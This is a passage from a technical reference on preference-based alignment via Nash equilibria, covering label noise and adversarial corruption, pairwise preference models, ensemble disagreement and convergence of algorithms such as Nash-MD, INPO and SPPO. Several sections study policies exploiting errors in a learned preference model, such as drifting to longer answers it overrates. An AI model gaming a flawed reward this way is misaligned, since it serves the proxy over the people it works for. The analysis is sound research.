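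Labelling errors do move the equilibrium when their rate depends on the pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models flips whose probability varies with the content and with how the two responses are related, though it assumes Bradley-Terry preferences. Suppose that, in the cycle with margins of 1/6, A and B are so hard to tell apart that labellers flip 40% of those labels and none of the others. The margin between A and B shrinks to a fifth of its true size, so the probability of C falls from 33% to 9%. Under the true preferences, the resulting policy wins only 43.9% of the time against A, however many labels the developer collects.

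As long as the flip rate on every pair is below one half, the majorities keep their directions, and the results on majority winners and the Smith set still apply. But if most labellers make the same mistake, such as choosing a confident wrong answer that they would reject if they checked it, the majority reverses. A developer cannot detect this from the labels, because a win rate of 60% in the data could mean a true 60% with no mistakes or a true 67% with a flip rate of 20%. The developer can tell the two apart only by having more careful judges relabel the pair.

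Unrepresentative labellers have a similar effect. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang et al., 2026) gives an example in which voters compare three language models. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3, each 80% of the time. Spanish speakers have the same preferences except that model 3 beats model 1, also 80% of the time, which creates a cycle.

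If 49% of the target population speaks English, the equilibrium puts about 49.5% probability on each of models 1 and 3. If English speakers supply 51% of the labels, the plug-in solution puts all its probability on model 1. Model 1 still wins 49.4% of comparisons with model 3 across the whole population, but only 20% among Spanish speakers, compared with 35% for the correct mixture. The win rate is therefore stable only on average over the population, and it can fall sharply within a group.

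### Corrupted labels

If an attacker can alter labels, more data cannot fully restore the win-rate guarantee. Suppose the attacker can change a fraction ε of the labels comparing two responses, G and H. Whether G's true win rate is 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, the attacker can make the labels split evenly, so no algorithm can tell which response is better. The best strategy is then to produce each response half the time, which wins 1/2 − ε/2 against the better one. With 4% of labels corrupted, no algorithm can guarantee a win rate above 48%.

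*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) derives upper bounds on the equilibrium gap for games between several agents. If the data cover every direction in which rewards can vary, the bound has one term that shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of comparisons, and another that is nearly proportional to the amount of corruption, ε, and does not shrink as m grows. Under unilateral coverage, this second term grows as √ε, so halving it requires reducing corruption to a quarter of its level.

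The square root arises because, with weaker coverage, the algorithm can do no better than keep every reward function whose average fit to the data is within a tolerance proportional to ε. That tolerance behaves like a squared error, so the error in the payoffs can scale as √ε. Nika and colleagues note that the known lower bounds are linear in ε and apply under uniform coverage, so whether √ε is unavoidable remains open. Their theorems also assume that each agent's preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards, so the results do not directly cover preference games with cycles.

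A developer who can bound the total error can train against the worst case within that bound. Ahmed and colleagues let an adversary choose both the rival policy and the preference function, as long as the function's KL divergence from the estimate, summed over all pairs, stays within a budget. In the cycle with margins of 0.02, a budget of 0.0008 can turn one majority into a tie. Within that budget, the even mixture still wins at least 49.1% of the time, while a policy that always produces A can win as little as 46%. Mixing helps because it spreads the policy's exposure to error over several pairs.

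Solving this game exactly is computationally hard, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an approximation whose value never exceeds that of the original, apart from a small, controllable error. In their small simulated games, the resulting policy had a better worst case than Nash-MD on every prompt. The guarantee holds only if the budget is large enough to include P*. A developer can use the number of labels to calculate a budget for sampling noise, but has to choose the allowance for bias by judgement.

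## How accurate learned preference models are where training takes the policy

Every bound so far takes the error in P-hat as given, but developers rarely measure it. They usually report test accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which P-hat favours the response that the labeller chose. This doesn't measure how far off P-hat's probabilities are. Suppose that in every pair, 75% of labellers prefer the better response. A perfect preference model has a test accuracy of 75%, but so does a model that always predicts a 99% chance that a labeller prefers the better response, even though it is off by 24 percentage points on every pair.

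Test accuracy is also measured on comparisons from the same source as the training data, whereas the win-rate guarantee depends on the responses that the trained policy and its rivals produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the difference in prediction quality between these two settings a generalisation gap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise argues that a learned reward has to stay reliable on the responses that optimisation leads to, however well it predicts existing labels.

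An error in the preference model can barely affect test accuracy and still determine what the policy learns. Suppose the reference policy writes long, bulleted answers 0.1% of the time, and the labelled pairs come from that policy. People prefer an ordinary answer to a bulleted one 70% of the time, but P-hat predicts the reverse. Only about 0.2% of test pairs compare a bulleted answer with an ordinary one, so the error lowers test accuracy by just 0.08 percentage points. A policy that always writes bulleted answers has a KL divergence of log 1000, or 6.9, from the reference, which gives a penalty of 0.055 at η = 125. Under P-hat, switching to bulleted answers raises the win rate over ordinary answers from 50% to 70%, a gain of 0.2 that far exceeds the penalty. The plug-in solution therefore writes bulleted answers almost every time, though people prefer them to ordinary ones only 30% of the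 time.

### How a pairwise model reads two responses

Ye and colleagues treated preference prediction as an instruction-following task. They fine-tuned a language model to read a prompt and two responses, marked A and B, and output the letter of the better one. P-hat is the probability that the model assigns to the letter A. Munos and colleagues used a similar model, instructing it to act as an expert rater and choose between summary 1 and summary 2. PairRM, a small model (0.4 billion parameters) that ends in a classifier, takes the prompt and the two responses joined by separators. All three are trained by raising the probability they assign to the recorded winners.

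Processing both responses together lets these models represent a cycle, but it also makes the order of the responses matter. A language model of this kind represents each word using only that word and the ones before it, so its representation of response B takes response A into account, but not the reverse.

Developers usually shuffle the order of the two responses in the training data so that neither position wins more often. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the outputs remain "highly asymmetric" despite this. Ye and colleagues shuffled the order in training but then used the probability of the letter A from a single order. This procedure doesn't ensure that the outputs for the two orders sum to one, which their theorems assume.

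The usual remedy for position bias is to average the model's outputs for the two orders. This removes the bias completely if it adds a fixed amount to the probability, but leaves some error if it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Suppose the true preference for a response is 80%, and the model adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. The predicted preference for the better response is then 92% when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, for an average of 76%. Averaging the log-odds instead recovers 80%. Each pair needs two queries, so comparing ten responses with one another takes 90 queries.

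Zhang, Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by reading each response separately. Their network turns a response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a fixed formula compares two embeddings. With two numbers per response, (a₁, a₂) for y and (b₁, b₂) for y′, the formula is

P-hat(y ≻ y′) = σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

Swapping the responses flips the sign inside σ, so the two probabilities always sum to one and a response ties with itself. If a₂ and b₂ are both fixed at 1, the expression inside σ becomes a₁ − b₁, which gives the Bradley-Terry model with a₁ and b₁ as scores.

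The formula can also produce a cycle. If the embeddings are drawn as arrows from a common point, the expression inside σ is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first to the second. If A, B and C are at 0°, 120° and 240°, each with a length of about 0.89, each response beats the next with log-odds of log 2, which reproduces the two-to-one cycle in the first table of this reference. Embeddings with more dimensions add up several terms of the same form, and 2K dimensions are enough to fit any table of log-odds for K responses. Comparing ten responses with one another takes ten model evaluations instead of 90.

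### What the benchmarks measure

In 2024, Ye and colleagues trained a pairwise model and a Bradley-Terry model from the same starting network and data, and compared them on RewardBench's fixed set of response pairs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues later compared their embedding model with a Bradley-Terry model in the same way, using about 80,000 training pairs from a different collection. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model chose the response labeled as better.

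| Study and base model | Preference model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, Gemma 2B | Bradley-Terry | 95.0 | 40.8 | 81.2 | 74.2 |
| | Pairwise | 96.0 | 40.5 | 82.8 | 80.7 |
| Ye and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Bradley-Terry | 99.4 | 65.0 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| | Pairwise | 98.9 | 65.2 | 89.5 | 94.8 |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, Gemma 2B | Bradley-Terry | 67.3 | 63.4 | 85.7 | 83.0 |
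| | Embedding | 79.6 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 88.6 |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Bradley-Terry | 88.6 | 85.8 | 91.5 | 96.5 |
| | Embedding | 93.6 | 87.5 | 91.1 | 95.4 |

In Ye and colleagues' results, almost all of the improvement was in reasoning, where the pairwise models gained 6.5 and 7 points. Their training data contained little maths or code, so they suggest that pairwise models may generalise better to unfamiliar material, which would matter a great deal for the guarantee. The gain probably doesn't come from the ability to represent cycles, because preferences for correct solutions over incorrect ones don't cycle. Seeing two solutions side by side may make the faulty step easier to spot. Evidence for this from the embedding model, which reads each solution alone, is mixed. It gained more than five points in reasoning with the smaller network but lost one with the larger.

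The embedding model's average advantage over Bradley-Terry on RewardBench shrank from 7.4 points at 2 billion parameters to 1.3 at 8 billion. Even the 1.3-point advantage is slightly inflated, because it comes from the best of four embedding sizes, chosen on the same benchmark. With the shortest embedding, the advantage at 8 billion was 0.8 points.

The difference is much larger on artificial cycles. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and rated responses, with preference cycles based on qualities such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The embedding model predicted every test comparison correctly, while the Bradley-Terry model got between 50% and 63% right. The researchers describe the Bradley-Terry results as random guessing, but three of the four are above 61%, and a model that gives each response a single score can get at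 most two of the three pairs in a cycle right. The test shows that the embedding model can learn cycles when they exist, but not that human labels contain many of them.

### What a more general model costs in labels

A model that can represent any table of preferences needs more labels than one that assumes each response has a score, because it can infer less about one pair from the others. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) work out how many more it needs in a case where both kinds of model are correct.

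Take K responses to one prompt, with n labels on every pair. Each response has a true score r, and people's preferences follow

P*(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ) = 1/2 + rᵢ − rⱼ

A free-form estimator uses each pair's observed win rate and nothing else. A score-based estimator adds up a response's observed margins over all the others and divides by K to get its score, then predicts each pair from the difference between the two scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error over all pairs is at most

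- free-form: √( log(K(K − 1)/δ) / (2n) )
- score-based: √( 2(K − 1) · log(2K/δ) / (nK²) )

The free-form bound is larger by a factor of order √K, so it requires order K times as many labels per pair. For ten responses, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the free-form estimator needs about 1,500 labels per pair and the score-based one about 430, or 67,500 and 19,400 in total. By the simple argument for the plug-in solution, either dataset would guarantee a win rate of at least 45% against any policy restricted to those ten responses. With 100 responses, the free-form estimator needs about 2,400 labels per pair and the score-based one about 66.

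These numbers come from upper bounds, so their ratio is only approximate, but comparing the estimators' variances gives a similar ratio. When all the pairs are nearly even, the variance of the estimate for one pair is about 1/(4n) for the free-form estimator and 1/(2Kn) for the score-based one. The free-form estimator therefore needs about K/2 times as many labels for the same accuracy, or five times as many for ten responses.

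Formenti and colleagues see this as one reason general preference models may be easier to exploit than reward models. But the example assumes that true scores exist, so it leaves out the error that a score-based estimator makes when preferences form a cycle. More labels do not remove that error.

Neural preference models are also much less flexible than the free-form extreme, because they use one set of parameters for every prompt and every pair. The embeddings alone restrict the model a good deal. With embeddings of eight numbers, 100 responses take 800 numbers to describe, compared with 100 scores or 4,950 separate pair probabilities. The disadvantage of generality for such a model should fall somewhere between those of the two estimators, but the example doesn't show where.

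### Where five models disagree

A developer who can't ask people about every new pair could instead train several preference models on different data and treat disagreement between their predictions as a sign that P-hat is unreliable. Formenti and colleagues tested this with five embedding models built on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, each trained on about 10,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, with no prompt shared between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger language model, supplied all the labels and acted as the oracle, so "error" below means disagreement with that model, not with a person.

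On 37,614 held-out comparisons, the average prediction of the five models differed from the oracle's preference 24.3% of the time. This error rate was 8% in the tenth of comparisons where the models' predictions varied least and 40.6% in the tenth where they varied most. Disagreement among the models is therefore a useful but fairly imprecise warning of error. Given one wrong and one correct prediction picked at random, the models disagree more on the wrong one 67% of the time.

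How close the average prediction is to one half was a slightly better warning, at 71%. That is unsurprising, because any model will often miss a single verdict on a close call. Such misses do little harm to the win rate, so a measure that finds them easily isn't necessarily more useful to the developer.

The five models' disagreement also sets a minimum for their error, because their average squared error on a pair is at least the variance of their predictions, whatever the true probability. On held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, the models' typical (root-mean-square) error is therefore at least 5 percentage points on the median pair and at least 14 points on a tenth of the pairs. The simple bound on the plug-in solution uses the largest error over all pairs, so for a typical model in this ensemble it could not guarantee even a 36% win rate.

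Formenti and colleagues then trained two policies to find pairs of answers that cause more disagreement. One policy, the Leader, answers a prompt. The other, the Follower, sees that answer and writes an alternative to make the five models disagree as much as possible. The Leader learns to write answers that limit how much disagreement the Follower can cause. Both policies start from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as the ensemble, and a KL penalty keeps them close to it.

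Training raised the average variance on new prompts from 0.0051 to 0.0139, as intended. To check for real errors, Formenti and colleagues queried the oracle 11 times on each of 1,600 response pairs from each pair of policies. They flagged a comparison if its disagreement would have been in the top tenth for the untrained policies.

| | Untrained policies | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and the oracle's preference was reversed | 4.4% | 9.6% |
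| Flagged and reversed, with the oracle at least 80% one way | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| All reversals, flagged or not | 34.3% | 19.4% |

The trained policies roughly doubled the yield of flagged errors, which helps a developer decide which pairs to send to human labellers, but they produced far fewer errors overall. The most likely explanation is that two answers from the same untrained model tend to be close in quality, so the ensemble easily misjudges which is better, whereas training made the answers easier to tell apart. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge the untrained model's higher overall error rate and limit their claim to errors that pass the disagreement threshold.

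The last row also shows that the warning flagged only about 13% of the untrained policies' reversals, compared with about half of the trained policies'. Models that share a base network and an oracle can make the same mistake, which disagreement between them cannot reveal.

The error rate depends heavily on the source of the responses. It was 24% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, 34% on pairs from the small model and 19% on pairs from the trained policies. Part of the variation may come from the number of oracle verdicts, since the UltraFeedback labels record one verdict each and the others average 11. None of these figures is the error rate on the pairs that Nash training would visit, because Nash training optimises for a high predicted win rate, while the Follower optimises for disagreement. Formenti and colleagues compare the Leader with a Nash-trained policy, but on win rates. They have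 not yet shown that labelling the flagged pairs and refitting the models makes the models more accurate.

### What happens as training continues

Measurements of over-optimisation began with reward models. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, fitted smaller proxy models to its labels and optimised against the proxies. According to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then fell.

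Aouad and colleagues repeated the exercise with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons to see how the number affects the peak. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They optimised by drawing up to 8,192 responses per prompt and keeping the one that the proxy scored highest. The peak gold reward grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M and 80.3% for one in √M. Because the first two fit almost equally well, the exact form is less certain than the very slow growth.

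Their theory gives a reason. Suppose the true scores of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then no method that uses M comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K from the starting policy can raise the average score by more than

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving farther from the reference stops helping once K exceeds the logarithm. For the 92,820 comparisons of Munos and colleagues, and with p at its maximum of 1, that happens at a KL divergence of about 12. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the most that the data can support by only 37%.

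The limit also applies to pairwise models, because the proof lets the policy use the labels in any way. But the proof assumes that preferences come from scores and that the scores of different responses are independent. Real preference models infer the quality of new responses from similar ones, so 12 is a rough guide for language models rather than an upper bound. The experiments used only scalar proxies, and another model produced the labels.

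The closest evidence for pairwise models comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, who trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with either a Bradley-Terry or an embedding preference model. They used self-play methods, in which the policy competes with its own latest version. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as judge and also reports a length-controlled win rate that adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. The table shows the third round of their own method, GPO, next to the best RewardBench average for each type and size of preference model.

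| Preference model used in training | RewardBench average | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 2B | 74.9% | 44.2% | 42.2% | 2,151 |
| Embedding, 2B | 82.3% | 48.3% | 37.7% | 2,582 |
| Bradley-Terry, 8B | 90.6% | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
| Embedding, 8B | 91.9% | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues emphasise the plain win rate, which was higher for policies trained against the embedding model than for those trained against the Bradley-Terry model in every round, at both model sizes and with both training methods. The length-controlled win rate was higher with the Bradley-Terry model in ten of the twelve comparisons, including all four in the final round. By the end of training, policies trained against the embedding model gave answers 17% to 65% longer.

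With the 8-billion-parameter embedding model, the last round of training made answers 54% longer, while the length-controlled win rate fell from 40.8% to 39.0%. The Bradley-Terry policy's win rate fell by a similar amount with almost no change in length, so longer answers can't be the only cause of such drops, though differences this small could be noise. The result at 2 billion parameters is less likely to be noise. The embedding model was more than seven points more accurate than the Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench, but the policy trained against it finished four and a half points lower in length-controlled win rate.

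## Whether training reaches the equilibrium of the learned game

Even a perfect preference model helps only if training finds the equilibrium it defines. Suppose that the strongest rival holds the trained policy's regularised payoff under P-hat to 1/2 − g, and that P-hat is within ε of P* on every pair. The two shortfalls add up, so for every rival π′

J(π, π′) ≥ 1/2 − g − ε

If P-hat is off by at most three percentage points and training leaves a shortfall g of four points, the guaranteed win rate is 43%. Measuring g requires finding the strongest rival, which is itself a training problem. A rival trained against the finished policy may not be the strongest, so it gives only a lower bound on g. Most of what is known about g therefore comes from convergence theorems.

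### Nash-MD in its exact form

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD to approach the KL-regularised equilibrium by mirror descent, a method that takes limited steps and measures their length by KL divergence. Let α be the step size. Each step starts by blending the current policy π_t with the reference policy:

π_mix(y) is proportional to π_t(y)^(1 − α/η) · π_ref(y)^(α/η)

This is a geometric mixture, which averages log-probabilities, so a response that either policy almost never produces stays rare. The next policy is the one that best trades off beating the mixture against staying close to it:

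π_next = argmax over π of α · P-hat(π ≻ π_mix) − KL(π‖π_mix)

The solution multiplies each response's probability under the mixture by exp(α · P-hat(y ≻ π_mix)) and rescales the results to sum to one.

The theorem tracks the KL divergence from the plug-in solution π_plug, here the regularised equilibrium under P-hat:

KL(π_plug‖π_next) ≤ (1 − α/η) · KL(π_plug‖π_t) + 2α²

Each step removes a fraction α/η of the divergence and adds at most 2α². The proof relies on the equilibrium scoring at least one half against every rival, including the mixture, so it needs P-hat to be complementary. With a constant step size, the bound levels off at 2αη. If α shrinks as 2η/(t + 2), the bound after T steps is

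KL(π_plug‖π_T) ≤ 8η²/(T + 1)

By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of k between two policies changes their win rates against any rival by at most √(k/2). Guaranteeing win rates within five percentage points of the equilibrium's therefore takes about 1,600η² steps, which is 640,000 at η = 20 and 25 million at η = 125. Munos and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps at η = 125. Even if every step had been exact, the bound on their policy's divergence from the equilibrium would be 12.5. The reference policy's divergence can be as high as η/2, or 62.5, so 12.5 is an improvement, but it is still too large to guarantee anything about win rates.

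### The last policy and the average policy

The Nash-MD bound applies to the last policy, which is the one a developer would deploy. Many older methods for solving games guarantee only that the average of all the policies approaches the equilibrium, and the last policy can be much worse than the average.

In the two-to-one cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, training by multiplicative weights with no KL penalty moves the policy away from the equilibrium, which is the even mixture. At each step, this method multiplies every response's probability by exp(α · win rate over the current policy) and rescales. Unless the policy starts at the even mixture, each step increases the even mixture's KL divergence from it. The increase is the logarithm of the average multiplier, less α/2, and Jensen's inequality makes this positive because the policy's average win rate against itself is one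 half. When A is common, C gains, then B gains because it beats C, and the swings grow. Eventually the policy produces almost only one response for long stretches, and a rival can then win nearly two-thirds of the time.

The average policy does much better. After T exact updates from the reference, no rival π′ wins more than

1/2 + KL(π′‖π_ref)/(αT) + α/8

of its comparisons with the average. For a rival with a KL divergence of 10, the best choice of α brings the excess down to five percentage points after 2,000 updates. But using the average, like the mixtures that regret bounds provide, means storing every model. Averaging the models' weights gives a single network, and Munos and colleagues tried this with Nash-EMA. Because a network's output is not linear in its weights, the averaged network need not behave like the average policy.

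A KL penalty can stop the swings from growing. Munos and colleagues did not expect plain self-play, in which the opponent is the current policy and not the mixture, to converge in its last policy, even for a table of probabilities. Later work proves that it does. In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang and colleagues keep the blending with the reference but calculate win rates against the current policy. Using the same shrinking step size, they obtain

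DualGap(π_T) ≤ constant · η/√(T + 1) + statistical error

where the statistical error is the 1/n term from their theorem on exact plug-in solutions. Payoffs run from −1 to 1, so a gap of 0.05 is 2.5 percentage points of win rate. The table gives the number of steps needed to bring the optimisation term below 0.05. One column takes the hidden constant as 1, while the other uses 24, which follows from multiplying the constants in two of their lemmas.

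| η on this scale | Steps if the constant is 1 | Steps if the constant is 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | about 230,000 |
| 20 | 160,000 | about 92 million |
| 62.5 (equivalent to 125 in Munos and colleagues) | about 1.6 million | about 900 million |

The square root probably makes these figures too high. The proof shows that the KL divergence from the plug-in solution falls as η²/T, then uses a bound on the duality gap that is proportional to the distance between the policies. Near the equilibrium of a regularised game, that game's own duality gap grows only with the square of the distance.

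A more serious limitation is that each step requires the exact expected payoff of every response against the current opponent. These payoffs can be computed for a small table but not for all the texts a language model could write.

### What changes in a neural network

The neural version of Nash-MD replaces each exact step with a sampled gradient. For a prompt x, it draws y from the current policy and y′ from the mixture, and changes the network's parameters in the direction

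∇log π(y|x) · [ P-hat(y ≻ y′|x) − 1/2 − (1/η) · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ]

On average, this is the gradient of the policy's regularised payoff against the mixture. A single pair gives only a noisy estimate, and the earlier problem of rare responses remains. The network also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that improves one answer can make others worse. In the theorem, each probability can instead change independently, as long as they sum to one.

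Munos and colleagues also change the mixture. Sampling from the geometric mixture of two language models would require a sum over all possible responses, so they mix the models' probabilities one token at a time, which gives a different distribution. Suppose both models start with token *a* or *b* with equal probability. After *a* they agree completely, but after *b* one model gives the two possible continuations probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other reverses them. With equal weights, the true geometric mixture starts with *a* 62.5% of the time because it gives more weight to openings after which the models agree. The token-by-token version starts with *a* 50% of the time. Differences like this can build up over a long response, and Munos and colleagues leave their effect to future work.

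In the theorem, the reference policy's weight in the mixture is 2/(t + 2), which falls to 0.125 after 14 steps and to 0.0002 after 10,000. The neural version keeps the weight fixed throughout training. If that training converges, the resulting policy is a best response to the mixture, whereas an equilibrium policy is a best response to itself.

Suppose that, in the cycle above, the reference produces A half the time and B and C a quarter each, and the KL penalty is negligible. A policy that is a best response to its own mixture with the reference then produces A less often than B or C, so that all three are equally likely in the mixture. With a weight of one half on the reference, the policy produces A 20% of the time and B and C 40% each, and wins only 46.7% of comparisons with B. With a weight of 0.125, one of the values that worked best in the experiments, it wins at least 49.5% against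 any rival, so a small fixed weight lowers the worst-case win rate only slightly in this example.

### Policies with shared parameters

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence for policies with shared parameters and gradients estimated from samples. The paper begins with plain self-play, in which the current policy produces both responses, a comparison determines the preferred one, and the parameters move along the resulting gradient. These updates match those of Online IPO, an existing alignment algorithm, except for a constant factor and a limit on extreme values.

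The theorem assumes that the policy and its regularised payoff change smoothly with the parameters, and that larger batches reduce the noise in the gradient. Its most demanding assumption, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least 2m times the policy's shortfall, up to an approximation error. This rules out flat regions where training would stall far from the equilibrium.

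Tiapkin and colleagues verify the assumptions for a softmax table with a single prompt and for a family of parametrisations in which every change to the parameters appreciably changes the policy. Large neural networks probably do not belong to that family, since many changes to their weights barely affect the output.

Under these assumptions, the last policy comes within ε of the equilibrium payoff with high probability, apart from the approximation error. For the single-prompt table, this takes on the order of 1/ε updates and 1/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. The general result for many prompts requires on the order of 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ comparisons, so halving ε takes 16 times as many comparisons.

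The result also requires η to be at most m/G², where G measures how far the policy can move for a given change in its parameters. This limit is needed because the opponent changes whenever the policy does. An update that improves the policy against its previous version may not help against the new one, and a larger η lets the best response change more after each update. The limit can be very strict. In a softmax table, the gradient for a response is proportional to its probability, so m is tiny if the reference almost never produces some response.

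It is unclear whether self-play needs this limit. Tiapkin and colleagues say that it could come from their method of proof, and it does not appear in the theorem for tables with exact updates. They also ran a simulation with a known preference function that the Bradley-Terry model could not represent. The shortfalls of Online IPO and the other baselines rose and fell during training, and Tiapkin and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the limit is necessary. That conclusion is too strong, because the simulation shows that self-play can be unstable but not that the instability begins at m/G².

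One remedy is to solve a series of easier games. Each game keeps the KL penalty towards the reference and adds a second penalty towards the solution of the previous game. At the equilibrium, successive solutions coincide, so the second penalty is zero and does not change the target. COMAL instead updates the reference itself, so its target is the equilibrium of the game without the KL penalty.

If the second penalty has c times the weight of the first, the policy π_k after k games satisfies

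KL(π_plug‖π_k) ≤ (1 + 1/(2c))^(−k) · KL(π_plug‖π_ref) + 2η²·ε_in

where ε_in measures how inexactly the developer solves each game. At η = 125 and c = 10, each game is as heavily regularised as one with η = 11.4. Bringing the first term down from its maximum of 62.5 to 0.0025 takes 208 games. Keeping the second term below 0.0025 requires solving each game until all the responses' payoffs, net of penalties, are within about 0.03 percentage points of a common value. The combined method needs the same order of updates and comparisons as plain self-play, and removes the upper limit on η.

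For language models, Tiapkin and colleagues use a simpler version, Nash Prox, which replaces the previous solution with a moving average of the network's weights. The theorem does not cover this replacement. In the simulation, Nash Prox had the smallest average shortfall over 25 runs. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of their language-model experiments because sampling from its mixture was too slow. They estimated that each configuration would have taken roughly a thousand GPU-hours.

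### Learning each step from comparisons

Another way to carry out a mirror-descent step is to turn it into a loss on comparison data. The difficulty is that the step depends on each response's win rate over the current policy, which is an average over everything that policy might produce. INPO, the algorithm that fails in Nan and colleagues' constructed game, avoids estimating this average. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, define for any two responses

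h(π; y, y′) = log[π(y)/π(y′)] − (α/η) · log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] − (1 − α/η) · log[π_t(y)/π_t(y′)]

This is the change in the log-odds of y against y′, measured from the blend of the reference and current policies. After an exact step, h equals α times the difference between the two responses' win rates over π_t. INPO instead samples both responses from π_t, obtains a label, and minimises the average of

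[ h(π; winner, loser) − α/2 ]²

Suppose G and H are the only responses and 70% of labellers prefer G. G's win rate over the current policy is 0.2 higher than H's, however often the policy produces each, so an exact step gives h = 0.2α. In the INPO loss, the target for h is α/2 for 70% of the labels and −α/2 for the other 30%, which also averages to 0.2α. With more responses, the two losses still have the same minimiser, because y′ comes from the current policy and the average label for y against y′ is therefore y's win rate over that policy. The equivalence fails if the pairs come from another policy. It also requires averages over unlimited data, so it does not determine how many labels each round needs.

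The regret bound for INPO's exact updates is of order

max(B/η, 1) · √(T·D)

where B limits how far any policy's log-probabilities can be from the reference policy's, and D is the largest KL divergence from the reference in the policy class. The argument in *Beyond Pessimism* shows that exact updates keep the log-probabilities within η of the reference, so the factor max(B/η, 1) is 1. A network trained on limited data may break this bound.

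D is harder to control. If the class contains a policy that always gives one particular response, and the reference produces that response with probability e⁻⁵⁰⁰, D is at least 500. The regret bound limits the average policy's duality gap to a multiple of √(D/T). If that multiple is 1 and D = 500, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.05 only after 200,000 rounds.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also prove that the last policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium falls like η²/T, but they trained for only three rounds. After three exact updates at η = 125, the bound is 100,000, while the reference policy's own divergence is at most 62.5. Three exact updates with a fixed step size α can change the relative probability of two responses by at most a factor of e^(3α), so stopping early acts like a stronger KL penalty. This may protect the policy from errors in P-hat, but then the equilibrium's guarantee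 cannot explain why the policy does well.

SPPO, which *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduced, uses multiplicative weights without a penalty towards the reference. It fits the change in each response's log-probability to

α · P-hat(y ≻ π_t) − log Z

where Z is the factor that makes the new probabilities sum to one. In each round, the current policy generates K responses to a prompt, and the preference model compares them with one another to estimate their win rates. If single win-or-lose labels on five independent opponents determine an estimate, its standard error can be as high as 22 percentage points, and reducing it to five takes 100 opponents. SPPO can estimate Z from B more responses, at a cost of order K·B comparisons, or replace log Z with a constant. The constant α/2 is too low by at most α²/8.

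SPPO's convergence theorem covers the average policy and assumes that the policy class can fit each round's update exactly, so it leaves out the error from a finite K. Independent sampling errors tend to cancel over many rounds, but errors in P-hat do not. *RSPO* (2025) warns that after several rounds SPPO can move far from the reference policy, to responses that a small preference model such as PairRM may score inaccurately.

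Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that INPO has an advantage over SPPO because it doesn't need to estimate win rates. However, *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) rewrites SPPO's loss so that it, too, needs only one win-or-lose label per pair. INPO's clearer advantage is that the normalizing factor Z cancels when the loss compares two responses to the same prompt.

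*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) also starts from win rates over the current policy, then fits the new policy by maximum likelihood. According to Zhang, Yu and colleagues, its practical version uses the direct preference optimisation loss as an approximation, because accurate win rates are hard to obtain. That loss fits log-odds, which changes the size of the steps. With only two responses, an exact mirror-descent step is 2.45 times as large for a 99% preference as for a 70% preference, while the log-odds are 5.4 times as large. A convergence proof for the exact step therefore does not automatically apply to the practical version.

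The table compares the algorithms whose guarantees are described above. If a guarantee takes the preference function as given and P-hat supplies the preferences, the guarantee holds under P-hat.

| Algorithm | Preference function in the theory | Policy class | Guarantee | Errors left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, exact | given | table of probabilities | last policy, regularised game | errors in P-hat, sampling, network fit |
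| Nash-MD, neural | learned | neural network | none | all of the above, fixed weight, token-by-token mixture |
| Self-play in *Beyond Pessimism* | learned from n comparisons | table of probabilities | last policy, regularised game under P* | biased labels, network fit |
| Self-play with shared parameters | given, through sampled comparisons | smooth, with no flat regions | last policy, if η is small enough | errors in P-hat |
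| Proximal-point self-play | given, through sampled comparisons | smooth, with no flat regions | last policy, no upper limit on η | errors in P-hat, moving average in Nash Prox |
| INPO | given | bounded distance from the reference | average and last policy, regularised game | errors in P-hat, finite labels per round, network fit |
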